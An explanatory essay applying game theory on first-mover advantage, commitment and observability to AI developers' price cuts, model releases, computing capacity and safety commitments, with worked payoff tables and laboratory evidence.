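# Does moving first give an AI developer a lasting advantage when rivals can see the move and answer it?

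## Moving first, being seen and being answered

A first-mover advantage is a gain that a player gets by acting before its rivals. The idea comes from game theory, the study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) credits the first demonstration to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that when two firms choose how much to produce, the one that commits first can benefit. AI developers face similar decisions when they cut a price, release a model or bind themselves to a safety rule. Rivals usually see the move and can copy, undercut, ignore or exploit it. It is an open question whether the first mover is still better off after rivals respond, and the answer may differ for prices, releases and safety rules.

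A price cut in November 2026 gives a small example. AI developers charge business customers by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word, and charge more for the text the model writes (output) than for the text the customer sends (input). On 9 November the American developer Anthropic released its new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the $10 and $50 it charged for the previous version. Eight days later its rival OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, also at $8 and $40 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The previous Astra had launched in September at $10 and $50 (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026).

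OpenAI may have planned on $8 all along, so the dates do not prove that it was answering Anthropic. An equal list price also does not make two models interchangeable, because the same document can come to more tokens on one model than on another, as Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) cautions. If OpenAI was answering Anthropic, then Anthropic's price advantage lasted a little over a week, after which it was charging less than before with no advantage over OpenAI.

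In game theory terms, Anthropic would be the *first mover*, the player who acts first, and OpenAI the *follower*, who sees that act before choosing its own. The follower's *best response* is the choice that benefits it most, given what the first mover has done. The *response lag* is the time the follower takes to notice the move and answer it. Noticing a published price takes almost no time. The *lasting advantage* is the part of the first mover's gain that remains after rivals have made their best response. If Anthropic gained new customers during the eight days, its lasting advantage is the profit from those who stayed after 17 November.

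Releasing a product earlier does not by itself make a company a first mover in this sense. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). A few hours are enough to change a price but not to build a model. If neither company knew the other's price when it set its own, a game theorist would treat the two moves as simultaneous, whichever was announced first. Any advantage of going first comes from commitment and from what the players know, not from the timing itself. The lecture summary in *Backward induction* (Open Yale Courses, 2008) makes this point about Stackelberg's model.

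### What makes a first move binding

A *commitment* is a move that is hard or impossible to take back. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the classic explanation of how giving up options can help the person who gives them up. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can see that he will refuse it. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the house sells for $16,000.

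The trick works only under two conditions. The buyer must be unable to reverse the commitment, and the seller must reliably learn of it. Schelling showed how either can fail. The seller might track down the third party and offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet, in which case the buyer was never really bound. Or the two might bargain by letter, with each offer binding from the moment of signature. Then both can sign final offers that are incompatible, before either letter arrives, and there is no sale. (What happens when the follower does see the move, but imperfectly, is a matter on which later theorists disagree.)

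Even a perfect commitment does not guarantee that the first mover wins. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move, but adds that the outcome still depends on the second player, whom the first does not control. A commitment can only change what the second player expects, and therefore which choice is best for that player.

By this standard most price cuts are weak commitments. Rivals see them at once, but the seller can undo them. In August 2026 OpenAI lowered the price of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which resells the model, described the new price as promotional and guaranteed it only through 21 November (*Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026), so competitors learned very little about what the model would cost after that date.

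### A pricing game with two moves, and with three

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar models, and each can either hold its price or cut it. If only one firm cuts, it takes customers from the other. If both cut, each keeps roughly the same customers but earns less from them. The numbers below are profits in arbitrary units.

| | B holds | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 7 |
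| **A cuts** | A gets 7, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Suppose A moves first, B sees the move and answers, and the game ends. *Backward induction* solves this game by starting from the last move and working back to the first, which rules out threats a player wouldn't carry out. Ohio State University's *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* explains that the method solves every finite game in which the players can see all earlier moves.

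B moves last. If A has held, B gets 5 by holding and 7 by cutting. If A has cut, B gets 2 by holding and 4 by cutting. B does better by cutting either way. A can work this out in advance, so it knows that holding will leave it with 2 and cutting with 4. A therefore cuts, B cuts too, and both get 4.

Both firms would have preferred 5 each. B would gladly promise beforehand to hold if A holds, but A has no reason to believe it, because once A has held, B earns 2 more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012) describe the same trap in a longer game, where the first player quits on the first day, and both lose by it, because neither can commit to cooperating later. B could escape with a device like the house buyer's bet, provided that the forfeit was larger than 2. It would also need somebody able to collect the forfeit and some way of telling whether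 B had broken its word, which are Schelling's two requirements for an enforceable promise. (Competition law generally forbids rivals to make each other such promises about prices, but the logic applies to promises of other kinds.)

Now suppose one rule changes, so that if A holds and B cuts, A can match the cut before play ends. A would match, because matching gives it 4 and staying put gives it 2. B can foresee this, so it expects a cut to bring it 4 rather than 7. Holding would bring it 5, so B holds if A does. A can therefore expect 5 from holding and, as before, 4 from cutting, so it holds too. Both firms get 5.

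The payoffs are the same in both versions, and A moves first in both, but now A can reply to B. A needs no special commitment to make its reply believable, because once B has cut, A would want to match the cut anyway. If A announces that it will match, Schelling suggests calling the announcement a "warning" and keeping "threat" for an announcement that one will do something one would rather not do when the time comes.

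The extra move helps only because A is limited to using it to answer a cut by B. If A could also cut after B had kept its price up, A would take 7 and leave B with 2, and B could no longer respond. B would see this coming and cut on its own turn to secure 4, and the firms would be back at 4 each. Who can reply last therefore matters as much as who moves first, because prices stay up in this game only if neither firm ever gets the chance to make a cut that the other cannot answer.

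This is a familiar worry in the economics of markets with few sellers. A firm has less reason to cut its price if it expects its rivals to cut theirs in reply. *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* (Farrell, 2023) describes the result as weaker competition and higher prices. The outcome in which both firms get 5 is good for the firms and bad for their customers. Prices may stay high even if only one firm thinks ahead. *Collusion and Coercion with Naive Rivals* (Brown and MacKay, 2023), a preliminary draft, models a market in which one firm can change its prices faster than the others, and finds that a fast enough firm can keep prices above the competitive level on its own.

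The game counts profits only when play is over, as if A matched B's cut before the cut had earned B anything. If A took a long time to respond, B might still find the cut worthwhile. The game also has only two sellers, whose costs never change. CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* reports that OpenAI attributed its price cuts of July 2026 partly to gains in efficiency, and that both it and Anthropic were under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. A firm whose costs have fallen may want to cut prices even if it is certain that its rival will match.

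Backward induction also requires each player to know what the other stands to gain and to expect the other to act on it. Schelling thought such knowledge an extraordinary assumption in most real conflicts. In simple laboratory games, the method predicts behavior fairly well. Huck and Müller had 20 pairs of economics students play a two-move game in which the first mover could secure the outcome it liked best. In the first round, all 20 followers chose their best response, and 15 of the 20 first movers made the choice that backward induction predicts. But by the second round, two followers were giving up money to punish first movers who had used the advantage of moving first.

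### Three meanings of "it pays to be first"

The claim that being first is an advantage can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

It can mean that moving first raises profits for a while. Suppose the profits in the table are daily, A and B have both been holding, and A cuts. Until B answers, A earns 7 a day instead of 5. Most moves that customers like will raise profits in this way, as long as rivals take more than a trivial amount of time to respond.

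It can also mean that the first mover is still better off after rivals have answered, which is the sense that matters for lasting advantage. Suppose B matches the cut after eight days. A has gained 16 by then, but it now earns 4 a day, 1 less than before anyone moved. After another 16 days the gain is gone, and each further day leaves A worse off than if neither had cut. A may still have been right to cut. If B was about to cut anyway, A would have earned only 2 a day by waiting, until it could respond. Judging a first move therefore requires knowing what the rival would have done without it, which outsiders can rarely observe.

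Finally, it can mean that the first mover does better than the second, which depends on the game. In Macmillan's *Sequential Games*, a textbook chapter, two film studios choose between opening in May and opening in December. Whichever chooses first takes May and earns $300 million, and the other takes December and earns $200 million. Moving second is better in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them, Anne, wins if the coins match. Columbia University's *Dynamic Games/Extensive-form Games* shows that Anne wins every time if the other player, Bob, has to show his coin first. In the pricing game, A and B do equally well in both versions, so the order doesn't put either ahead.

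A first mover can gain from its move and still do worse than the follower. Schelling remarked in 1956 that price leadership may be an unprofitable distinction that small firms avoid and the large firm takes on because it has to. A company in that position might be right to move, even if it would have preferred another company to do so.

Price cuts, model releases and safety commitments differ in how well they meet Schelling's two conditions. A price cut is highly visible because it appears on a public price list, but the developer can reverse it almost as quickly as it made it. Rivals can see a release on the day it happens, though most of the preparation is hidden. Whether the developer can take the release back depends on its form. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and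 run. Rivals can read a safety commitment but can seldom check from outside whether the developer is keeping it, and the developer can rewrite it unless it is backed by a law or a contract.

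## Why the first mover gains in some markets and the follower in others

Even a visible and binding first move can leave the mover worse off than the rival who answers it. The result depends largely on whether the two firms' choices are *strategic substitutes*, where more from one makes the other want to do less, or *strategic complements*, where more from one makes the other want to do more.

Firms' choices are substitutes if the follower's best response is to choose less when the leader chooses more, and complements if its best response is to choose more. The textbook example of substitutes is firms choosing how much to produce, and that of complements is firms choosing prices. Between two identical firms, the leader has the advantage when choices are substitutes and a disadvantage when they are complements. Hamilton, Bontems and Lepore (2013), in *Oligopoly Intermediation, Relative Rivalry,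 and the Mode of Competition*, credit the first finding to Stackelberg and the second to the economist Esther Gal-Or, who published it in 1985.

### When firms choose how much to produce

In the simplest version of Stackelberg's model, two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts they produce. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to produce q₁, its own profit is q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest when q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. So for every extra unit that firm 1 produces, firm 2 wants to produce half a unit less.

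If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output.

If firm 1 instead moves first, it knows that firm 2 will respond by producing (1 − q₁)/2. The price will then also be (1 − q₁)/2, so firm 1's profit will be q₁(1 − q₁)/2. This profit is largest when firm 1 produces 1/2. Firm 2 then cuts its output to 1/4, and the price falls from 1/3 to 1/4, which benefits buyers. Firm 1 earns 1/8 and firm 2 earns 1/16, a little over half of what firm 2 would have earned in simultaneous play. Firm 2 is worse off for having more information than before, because firm 1 could count on firm 2 having it.

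The leader's gain depends on being committed to its output. Once firm 2 has settled on 1/4, firm 1 could raise its earnings from 0.125 to 0.141 by cutting its own output to 3/8. If firm 2 suspects that firm 1 can still cut back, it has less reason to limit its own output.

The leader can also lose its advantage by revealing what it knows. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) studies a leader whose output reveals its private information about demand. A large output would signal strong demand to the follower, so the leader produces less than it otherwise would to make demand look weak. The follower can still infer what the leader knows about demand, as long as that information has any value. In a wide range of cases, the follower earns more than the leader.

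### When firms choose prices

Two firms with similar but not identical products face a different problem. In the model that van Damme and Hurkens (2001), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, use, firm i sells 1 − pᵢ + apⱼ units, where pᵢ is its own price and pⱼ is its rival's. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much a firm's sales rise when its rival becomes more expensive. If a is 0.5 and production costs nothing, a firm's best response is to charge (1 + 0.5pⱼ)/2, so it follows a quarter of any change in its rival's price, up or down. Their formulas then give these results:

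| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each firm, moving at the same time** | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| **Leader** | 0.714 | 0.625 | 0.446 |
| **Follower** | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.460 |

The leader charges more than the 0.667 it would charge in simultaneous play. At that price, each firm is doing as well as it can given the other's price, so a small increase barely lowers its profit, since the higher price nearly makes up for the lost sales. The increase is profitable only if the rival sees it before setting its own price, because the rival then raises its price too and some customers return to the leader.

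However, both firms would rather follow, because the leader has to keep its high price while the follower sets a slightly lower one and takes some of the leader's customers. Compared with simultaneous play, the leader gains about 0.002 and the follower about 0.016, eight times as much.

A leader that cut its price would do worse still. If it cut to 0.6, the follower would cut to 0.65, and the leader would earn 0.435 and the follower 0.423. The leader would earn more than its rival but less than the 0.444 it would earn if both moved at once. In this model, a price cut is never a good use of the first move.

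### Who goes first

So far we have assumed that one firm leads. In 1990 the economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed two games in which the firms choose their own timing. Van Damme and Hurkens adopt one of these games, in which each firm either sets its price in the first of two periods or waits for the second. A firm that waits sees any price its rival has already set.

When firms compete on price, each would prefer that the other lead. But if both wait, they set prices in the second period without seeing each other's, and either would have done slightly better by leading. The game therefore has two stable outcomes with a leader, one for each possible leader.

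When two firms compete on quantity, both want to lead. In Hamilton and Slutsky's other game, the firms announce when they will move before they choose what to do. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) shows that both firms will then choose to move early, so they end up moving simultaneously. Stackelberg's leader earns more than its rival only if something stops the rival from moving just as early.

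Van Damme and Hurkens suppose that one firm has lower costs, and determine which firm leads on price by asking which risks more by waiting. They use risk dominance, a criterion from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Players who are unsure which of two stable outcomes to expect adjust their beliefs step by step until they settle on the less risky one. At first, each firm expects the other to set a price early, so both plan to wait. As each gives more weight to the chance that the other will also wait, the low-cost firm is the first to switch to setting its price early, and it becomes the leader.

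Part of the reason is that the high-cost firm has more to gain from following. If a is 0.5 and the firms' unit costs are 0.25 and 0.75, the high-cost firm gains 0.0077 by following rather than leading, while the low-cost firm gains 0.0063. The low-cost firm also expects its rival to charge a high and fairly predictable price, which makes committing attractive. The high-cost firm expects a lower and less predictable price, and that uncertainty gives it a reason to wait until it sees the price. When the difference in costs is small, the high-cost firm ends up with the higher profit.

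This result is somewhat fragile. Van Damme and Hurkens also analyze a simplified game in which each firm can only post its ideal leader's price or wait, and under the same criterion the *high-cost* firm leads. They argue that this game misstates the risks because it doesn't let a nervous firm first switch to a safer, lower price. Their defense is reasonable, but it makes the prediction depend on a detailed theory of how managers reason.

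Amir and Stepanova (2006), in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, show that a firm with a large enough cost lead does better by moving first, even when firms compete on price. Van Damme and Hurkens exclude such cases by keeping both firms' costs below 1, but their formulas can illustrate the point. If one firm has no costs and the other has a unit cost of 1.3, the high-cost firm sells very little, and the low-cost firm earns 0.709 by leading and 0.707 by following. A firm gains from following only if the leader raises its price by a useful amount, and a leader with thin margins and few customers hardly raises its price at all. An AI developer that could run its models far more cheaply than anyone else might therefore have nothing to gain by waiting for its rivals to post their prices.

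### Effort in a contest

Research looks more like a contest than like selling a product. Players in a contest spend effort to improve their chance of a prize and don't get that effort back if they lose. The economist Avinash Dixit analyzed such contests in 1987. *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) recounts his main finding, which applies when one of two players is more likely to win. Near the equilibrium of the game in which both move at once, the favorite pushes harder when the laggard does, but the laggard eases off when the favorite pushes harder.

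An invented example shows why. Let the prize be worth 1, let each unit of effort cost 1, and let the favorite's effort count double. If the favorite spends x and the laggard spends y, the favorite wins with probability 2x/(2x + y). Solving the game for each order of moves gives:

| | Favorite's effort | Laggard's effort | Favorite's chance of winning | Favorite's expected gain | Laggard's expected gain |
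|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both move at once** | 0.222 | 0.222 | 67% | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| **Favorite moves first** | 0.500 | 0 | 100% | 0.500 | 0 |
| **Laggard moves first** | 0.188 | 0.125 | 75% | 0.563 | 0.125 |

A favorite that moves first puts in so much effort that the laggard gives up. This raises the favorite's payoff from 0.444 to only 0.5, because winning takes so much effort. A laggard that moves first commits to a low effort. The favorite then reduces its effort too, and both save more on effort than they lose in other ways. Both players therefore want the laggard to go first. Two papers from the early 1990s, one by Kyung Hwan Baik and Jason Shogren and one by Wolfgang Leininger, proved that the laggard does go first in Dixit's type of contest when the players choose their own timing.

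Dixit's finding holds only close to the equilibrium. In the example, the laggard responds to more effort from the favorite with more of its own until the favorite's effort passes 0.125, and then starts to ease off. The finding also depends on the players being unequal. If they are evenly matched, neither gains by committing to slightly more or less effort than it would choose if both moved at once.

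A fixed prize is another strong assumption. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi let the prize shrink as the players put in more effort, as it might in a war that damages the disputed territory. Each player's effort then reduces both its rival's chance of winning and the value of the prize, and the earlier ordering no longer always holds. The players may choose to move at the same time, the favorite may lead, and even evenly matched players can have a reason to commit.

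### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments support the theory's predictions about who gains from a given order of moves, but give much less support to its predictions about who will choose to lead. Kübler and Müller (2001), in *Simultaneous and sequential price competition in heterogeneous duopoly markets*, assigned participants the roles of leader and follower. As the theory predicts, leaders charged more, on average, than sellers in a market where both moved at once. Followers earned more than they would have in that market, but leaders did not, although the theory predicts a tiny gain for them.

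Fonseca (2019), in *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs*, let participants choose when to set their prices in a market much like van Damme and Hurkens's. Students played a low-cost or a high-cost firm for 30 rounds, using a table that showed the profits from every combination of prices. Some changed partners between rounds and others kept the same one. Half of the 144 participants were in control sessions, where both firms always set their prices at the same time.

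Low-cost firms were more willing to lead than high-cost firms. When partners changed, low-cost firms priced early 30% of the time and high-cost firms 16%. With fixed partners, the figures were 52% and 13%. But both firms often waited, in 61% of rounds with changing partners and 43% with fixed ones. The figures for fixed partners come from only six pairs.

Fonseca suggests that waiting appealed to participants because it reduced uncertainty and cost them little. The experiment's demand and cost formulas support this. Under them, a successful leader earns less than half a percent more than a firm in simultaneous play, so a firm gives up little by waiting to see whether its rival goes first.

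Sequential pricing also seems to raise prices, as the theory suggests. Heggedal, Helland and Moen (2023), in *Sequential Price Setting*, tested a different model of price competition, whose main prediction is that prices rise to the monopoly level when sellers move in turn. Their results strongly support the direction of the effect, although a fair number of participants still set low prices.

When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the experiment in *Stackelberg beats Cournot* found higher total output when one firm moved first than when both moved at once, whether or not participants kept the same partner. But leaders rarely emerge when participants choose when to move. Fonseca describes an earlier test of Hamilton and Slutsky's game by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann, in which only about 5% of observations matched the predicted outcomes. Some followers punished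 a leader for producing a lot, as some students did in Huck and Müller's simpler game. In a later version with unequal costs, most participants chose to produce in the first period, so again there was usually no leader.

In *Competing for market shares*, Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke (2019) ran contests between evenly matched players and found that the order of moves made a difference, although it should not have.

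### Capacity, prices and research effort at AI developers

Computing capacity is the closest thing AI developers have to Stackelberg's output. A data center takes a long time to build and is hard to put to a completely different use, so building one is a much stronger commitment than publishing a price. Capacity can matter even if developers compete on price from day to day. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 1983 result by David Kreps and José Scheinkman showing that firms that build capacity first and then set prices can end up with the same outcome as if they had chosen quantities. A developer that builds first could then gain at its rivals' expense if they respond by building less.

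Several things could spoil that advantage. Developers add capacity in stages, so a rival can start building before the leader has finished. Romano and Yildirim (2005) find that when firms can act in either of two periods, the result can be a "partial leadership" between Stackelberg's outcome and simultaneous play. Rivals may also infer from a large chip order that the buyer expects strong demand, which is Gal-Or's problem of the leader who reveals too much. Developers also use the same chips to serve customers, which resembles producing output, and to train new models, which is effort in a research contest. In such a contest, a rival that is ahead might respond by building *more*.

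Prices are probably strategic complements, because a developer whose rival has become cheaper usually has more reason to cut its own price. OpenAI's November price cut, eight days after Anthropic's, fits this pattern. But the opposite can happen when firms compete for inputs as well as customers, as they do in the model of Hamilton and colleagues. A firm that cuts its price sells more, so it needs more inputs and drives up what its rival pays for them. If competition for inputs is strong enough relative to competition for customers, the rival's best response is to raise its own price. AI developers that compete for scarce chips and electricity could be in that position. A rival with no spare capacity may also have little use for the extra customers that a matching cut would bring.

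Research effort probably fits Dixit's contest best, at least where one developer is clearly ahead. Several developers can sell models at once, so there may be no single winner, but the same mathematics works if the chance of winning is treated as a share of the market. If the leader kept changing, the contest would be closer to Dixit's evenly matched case, where a developer gains nothing by committing to a little more or less effort.

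The most informative events for telling these cases apart are those that directly affect only one developer, such as a refused building permit, a late delivery of chips or an efficiency gain that rivals cannot yet copy. Other events can make developers move together for a shared reason. Cheaper chips may lead every developer to build more, even if each would have built less in response to its rivals alone, and two price cuts in the same month may both reflect a new way of running models cheaply. If one developer's data center is delayed and its rivals expand their plans to fill the gap, capacity is a strategic substitute, whereas if they scale back too, it is a strategic complement. A price cut made possible by one developer's own efficiency gain gives a similar test. Matching cuts would point to complements, while higher prices or tighter usage limits at rivals would suggest that the developers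 were competing for inputs.

Researchers could test whether a developer's response to a rival depends on its position. The favorite should speed up when a laggard unexpectedly increases its effort, and the laggard should ease off when the favorite unexpectedly increases its own. This would be difficult to check because outsiders, including rivals, seldom learn how much computing capacity or staff time went into a new model.

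## What rivals must be able to see

Stackelberg's leader gains because the follower sees how much the leader has produced and produces less in response. Schelling required that the other side reliably learn of a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that if there is even a slight chance that the follower misperceives the leader's move, the whole advantage of moving first can disappear.

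### When the follower may be misinformed

Huck and Müller designed their two-move game to test this claim. Its payoffs, in German marks, resemble those of a market where the leader chooses high or moderate output and the follower chooses moderate or low output.

| | Follower produces a little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | Leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | Leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
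| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | Leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | Leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

A follower that sees the leader's output correctly does best by producing a little if the leader has produced a lot, and a moderate amount otherwise. The leader can therefore expect 4.80 from a large output and 3.20 from a moderate one. If both choose at once, the leader earns 1.60 more from a moderate output than from a large one, whatever the follower does. Both then produce moderate amounts and the leader gets 3.20, which is 1.60 less than it gets by moving first.

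Now suppose the follower gets only a report of the leader's output, and one report in a hundred is wrong. Economists call such errors noise. In an *equilibrium*, each player correctly expects the other's plan and has no better plan of its own. The leader can no longer be certain to produce a lot in equilibrium. If it were, the follower would expect that, dismiss any report of a moderate output as an error, and produce a little regardless. The leader could then earn more, 6.40, by switching to a moderate amount.

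If the follower is instead sure that the leader has produced a moderate amount, it dismisses any report of a large output as an error. The leader would then gain nothing by producing a lot, because the follower wouldn't produce less in response, so both produce moderate amounts. They would produce the same amounts if they moved at the same time, and Bagwell showed that this is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. The result holds for any amount of noise, however small.

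### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

Bagwell's result depends on considering only equilibria in which neither player randomizes. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomize. When there is little noise, its outcome is close to the one the leader would get if the follower saw the leader's move perfectly.

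With Huck and Müller's payoffs, for example, suppose that 10% of reports are wrong and the leader produces a lot 90% of the time. A report of moderate output is then equally likely to be right or wrong, because the leader produces a lot and is misreported 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and produces a moderate amount and is correctly reported 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). Given those odds, the follower expects 2.80 from either choice. If it responds to such reports by producing a little 37.5% of the time, the leader expects 4.60 from either of its own choices and has no reason to change how often it makes each one. If only 1% of reports are wrong, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time and expects about 4.78. Both payoffs are much closer to the 4.80 that a perfectly visible leader gets than to the 3.20 it gets when both move at once.

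The follower reads the report in this equilibrium because the leader is a little unpredictable. However, the game has a third equilibrium, also randomized, in which the leader rarely produces a lot and expects only 3.40 with 10% noise. Van Damme and Hurkens had to add a theory of how players choose among equilibria, built partly on the work of Harsanyi and Selten, to conclude that players would settle on the one that favors the leader. Other theories give different results. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, cite work by the economists Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag, who found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they examined led to the same outcome as simultaneous play.

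### What leaders did in the experiment

Huck and Müller ran their game with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each of three noise levels. In the versions with noise, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, put it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Followers chose before they could open the envelope. Everyone played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose to produce a lot.

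| Wrong reports | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| **1%** | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| **10%** | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Noise of 1% did no lasting harm to the leaders' willingness to lead. Noise of 10% put most of them off at first, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but by the fifth round as many were leading as in the version without noise. In an extra session with 10% noise, 11 leaders played ten rounds. Three of them led in the first round and nine in each of the last three. (Huck and Müller put the decline in the version without noise down partly to boredom, since the participants had understood the game by the second round.)

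Leaders benefited because followers mostly believed the reports. Across all the sessions with noise, followers told of a large output refused to hold down their own in only 16 of 212 cases. If followers always believe the report, a leader facing 10% noise earns an average of 4.48 by producing a lot and 3.52 by producing a moderate amount. In this game, leading remains the better choice until a quarter of the reports are wrong.

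This is good evidence against the claim that slight noise wipes out the first mover's advantage, at least in a game with two choices, small stakes and an error rate that everybody knows. Huck and Müller expect that with more choices, play might settle somewhere between leadership and simultaneous play. The leaders also needed practice, but a company seldom makes the same large strategic decision five times against new opponents. The first round with 10% noise, when 13 of 20 leaders held back, may therefore better predict what a company would do.

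### When looking costs something

A follower may also have to pay to find out what the leader has done. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) studied contests like Dixit's in which the second player can pay a small fee to see the first player's effort. They found that the advantage of moving first disappears however small the fee is. The follower can work out how much effort the leader will choose, so it has no reason to pay the fee. The leader knows that the follower won't look, so it chooses the same effort as it would if both moved at once.

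A little randomizing doesn't restore the leader's advantage in these contests. Effort can take any value, and exactly one level is best for the leader given what it expects of the follower, so the leader would rather choose that level than randomize. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an exception when the follower can choose how precise an observation to pay for. But in his model, a leader that randomizes leaves the choice to a device or a trusted third party, and few companies would set their research budgets that way.

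Morgan and Várdy find, by contrast, that the leader keeps its full advantage when the follower can pay a small fee to see what the leader's effort has achieved. In their example, the long jump, the second jumper sees how far the first one jumped but not how hard he tried. Luck affects the distance, so even a follower who knows the leader's plan perfectly learns something from looking and is willing to pay for it. For an AI developer, this suggests that a finished model may influence rivals more than a research budget, since a rival that has guessed the budget correctly still doesn't know how good the model will be.

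The same problem affects the pricing and output games of the previous section. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in standard versions of both, when the follower must pay even a small cost to see the leader's move, the firms earn the same profits as if the move were invisible. This result assumes fully rational players, and the leader's advantage returns when they are prone to error. It also assumes that the leader doesn't know whether the follower has paid to look, as Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter point out in *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information* (2019).

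That assumption matters because a follower may want the leader to know that it is watching, or may want to hide it. In the output game, the follower earned less when the leader could count on being seen, so the follower would want the leader to believe that it never looks. In the pricing game, both firms earned more when one followed the other, so the follower would want the leader to know that it checks prices regularly.

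### How much doubt a follower needs

Bagwell's argument and Morgan and Várdy's both depend on the follower being certain of the leader's move before seeing any evidence of it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that followers are almost never that certain, because people are at least slightly unsure of each other's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Information about the move is useful to a follower with real doubts, and once the follower acts on what it learns, the leader can influence it again.

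Fan and colleagues show this for prices. In their model, if each firm knows the other's costs, slight noise destroys price leadership, and no equilibrium in which firms randomize restores it. If costs are private, the follower may be unable to predict the leader's price even if it knows exactly how the leader sets prices, because it doesn't know the leader's cost. The follower then has a reason to look at the price, and price leadership survives slight noise.

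With Huck and Müller's payoffs, the follower does best to produce a little if it thinks the leader has probably chosen a large output, and a moderate amount otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a surprising report should then change the follower's choice only if the follower's earlier doubt was greater than the report's error rate. A follower that is 95% sure of the leader's output should act on a contrary report that is wrong 1% of the time, and ignore one that is wrong 10% of the time. Bagwell's follower has no doubt, so any noise makes it ignore the report. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs, but in other games too, weak evidence will not change the choice of a rival that is already confident.

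Sometimes the follower sees the leader's move either perfectly or not at all, as when a company's plans may or may not leak. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyze a game like this in which the leader earns 7 if the follower makes room for it and 6 in simultaneous play. The leader keeps its full advantage if the chance of being seen is at least 3/4, and loses all of it at 2/3 or below. In between, the leader randomizes and keeps part of it. The leader in this game therefore doesn't need to be seen every time, but an occasional leak would not be enough to preserve its advantage.

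### What rivals can see at an AI developer

The moves open to AI developers range from very visible to almost invisible. The entries below are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Move | Who can see it | How soon | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| **List price** | Anyone | The same day | Almost perfectly, though private discounts and the seller's future plans stay hidden |
| **Public release** | Anyone with access to the model | The same day, plus time for testing | Very well for the fact of the release, fairly well for the model's abilities, poorly for what it cost to build |
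| **Capability of unreleased models** | Staff, and outsiders whom the developer lets in | Often not until release | Poorly, through leaks and selective announcements |
| **Text of a safety policy** | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | The same day | Perfectly for the words, less well for how the developer will interpret them |
| **Compliance with the policy** | Staff, and any evaluators whom the developer admits | Months later, or never | Poorly, because a breach may leave no public trace |
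| **Training pause** | Staff, and perhaps suppliers of computing power | At once if the developer announces it, otherwise after a long delay | Well for the announcement, poorly for whether training has really stopped |

Bagwell's problem hardly arises for prices, because reading a price list takes almost no effort, rivals rarely misread one, and no developer can be sure in advance what its rivals will charge. Releases are nearly as visible as prices. They resemble Morgan and Várdy's long jump, since rivals can test the result even if they never learn how much effort went into it.

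Safety commitments are much harder to check. Suppose a rival thinks there is only a 5% chance that a developer will keep an expensive safety promise, and then sees evidence that it has. If such evidence is wrong 10% of the time, the rival should raise its estimate to 32%, so a broken promise is still more likely. If the evidence is wrong 1% of the time, the estimate rises to 84%. When rivals are this doubtful and the evidence is weak, they won't respond to a kept promise. The developer then has one less reason to keep it, though it may have others, such as preventing accidents.

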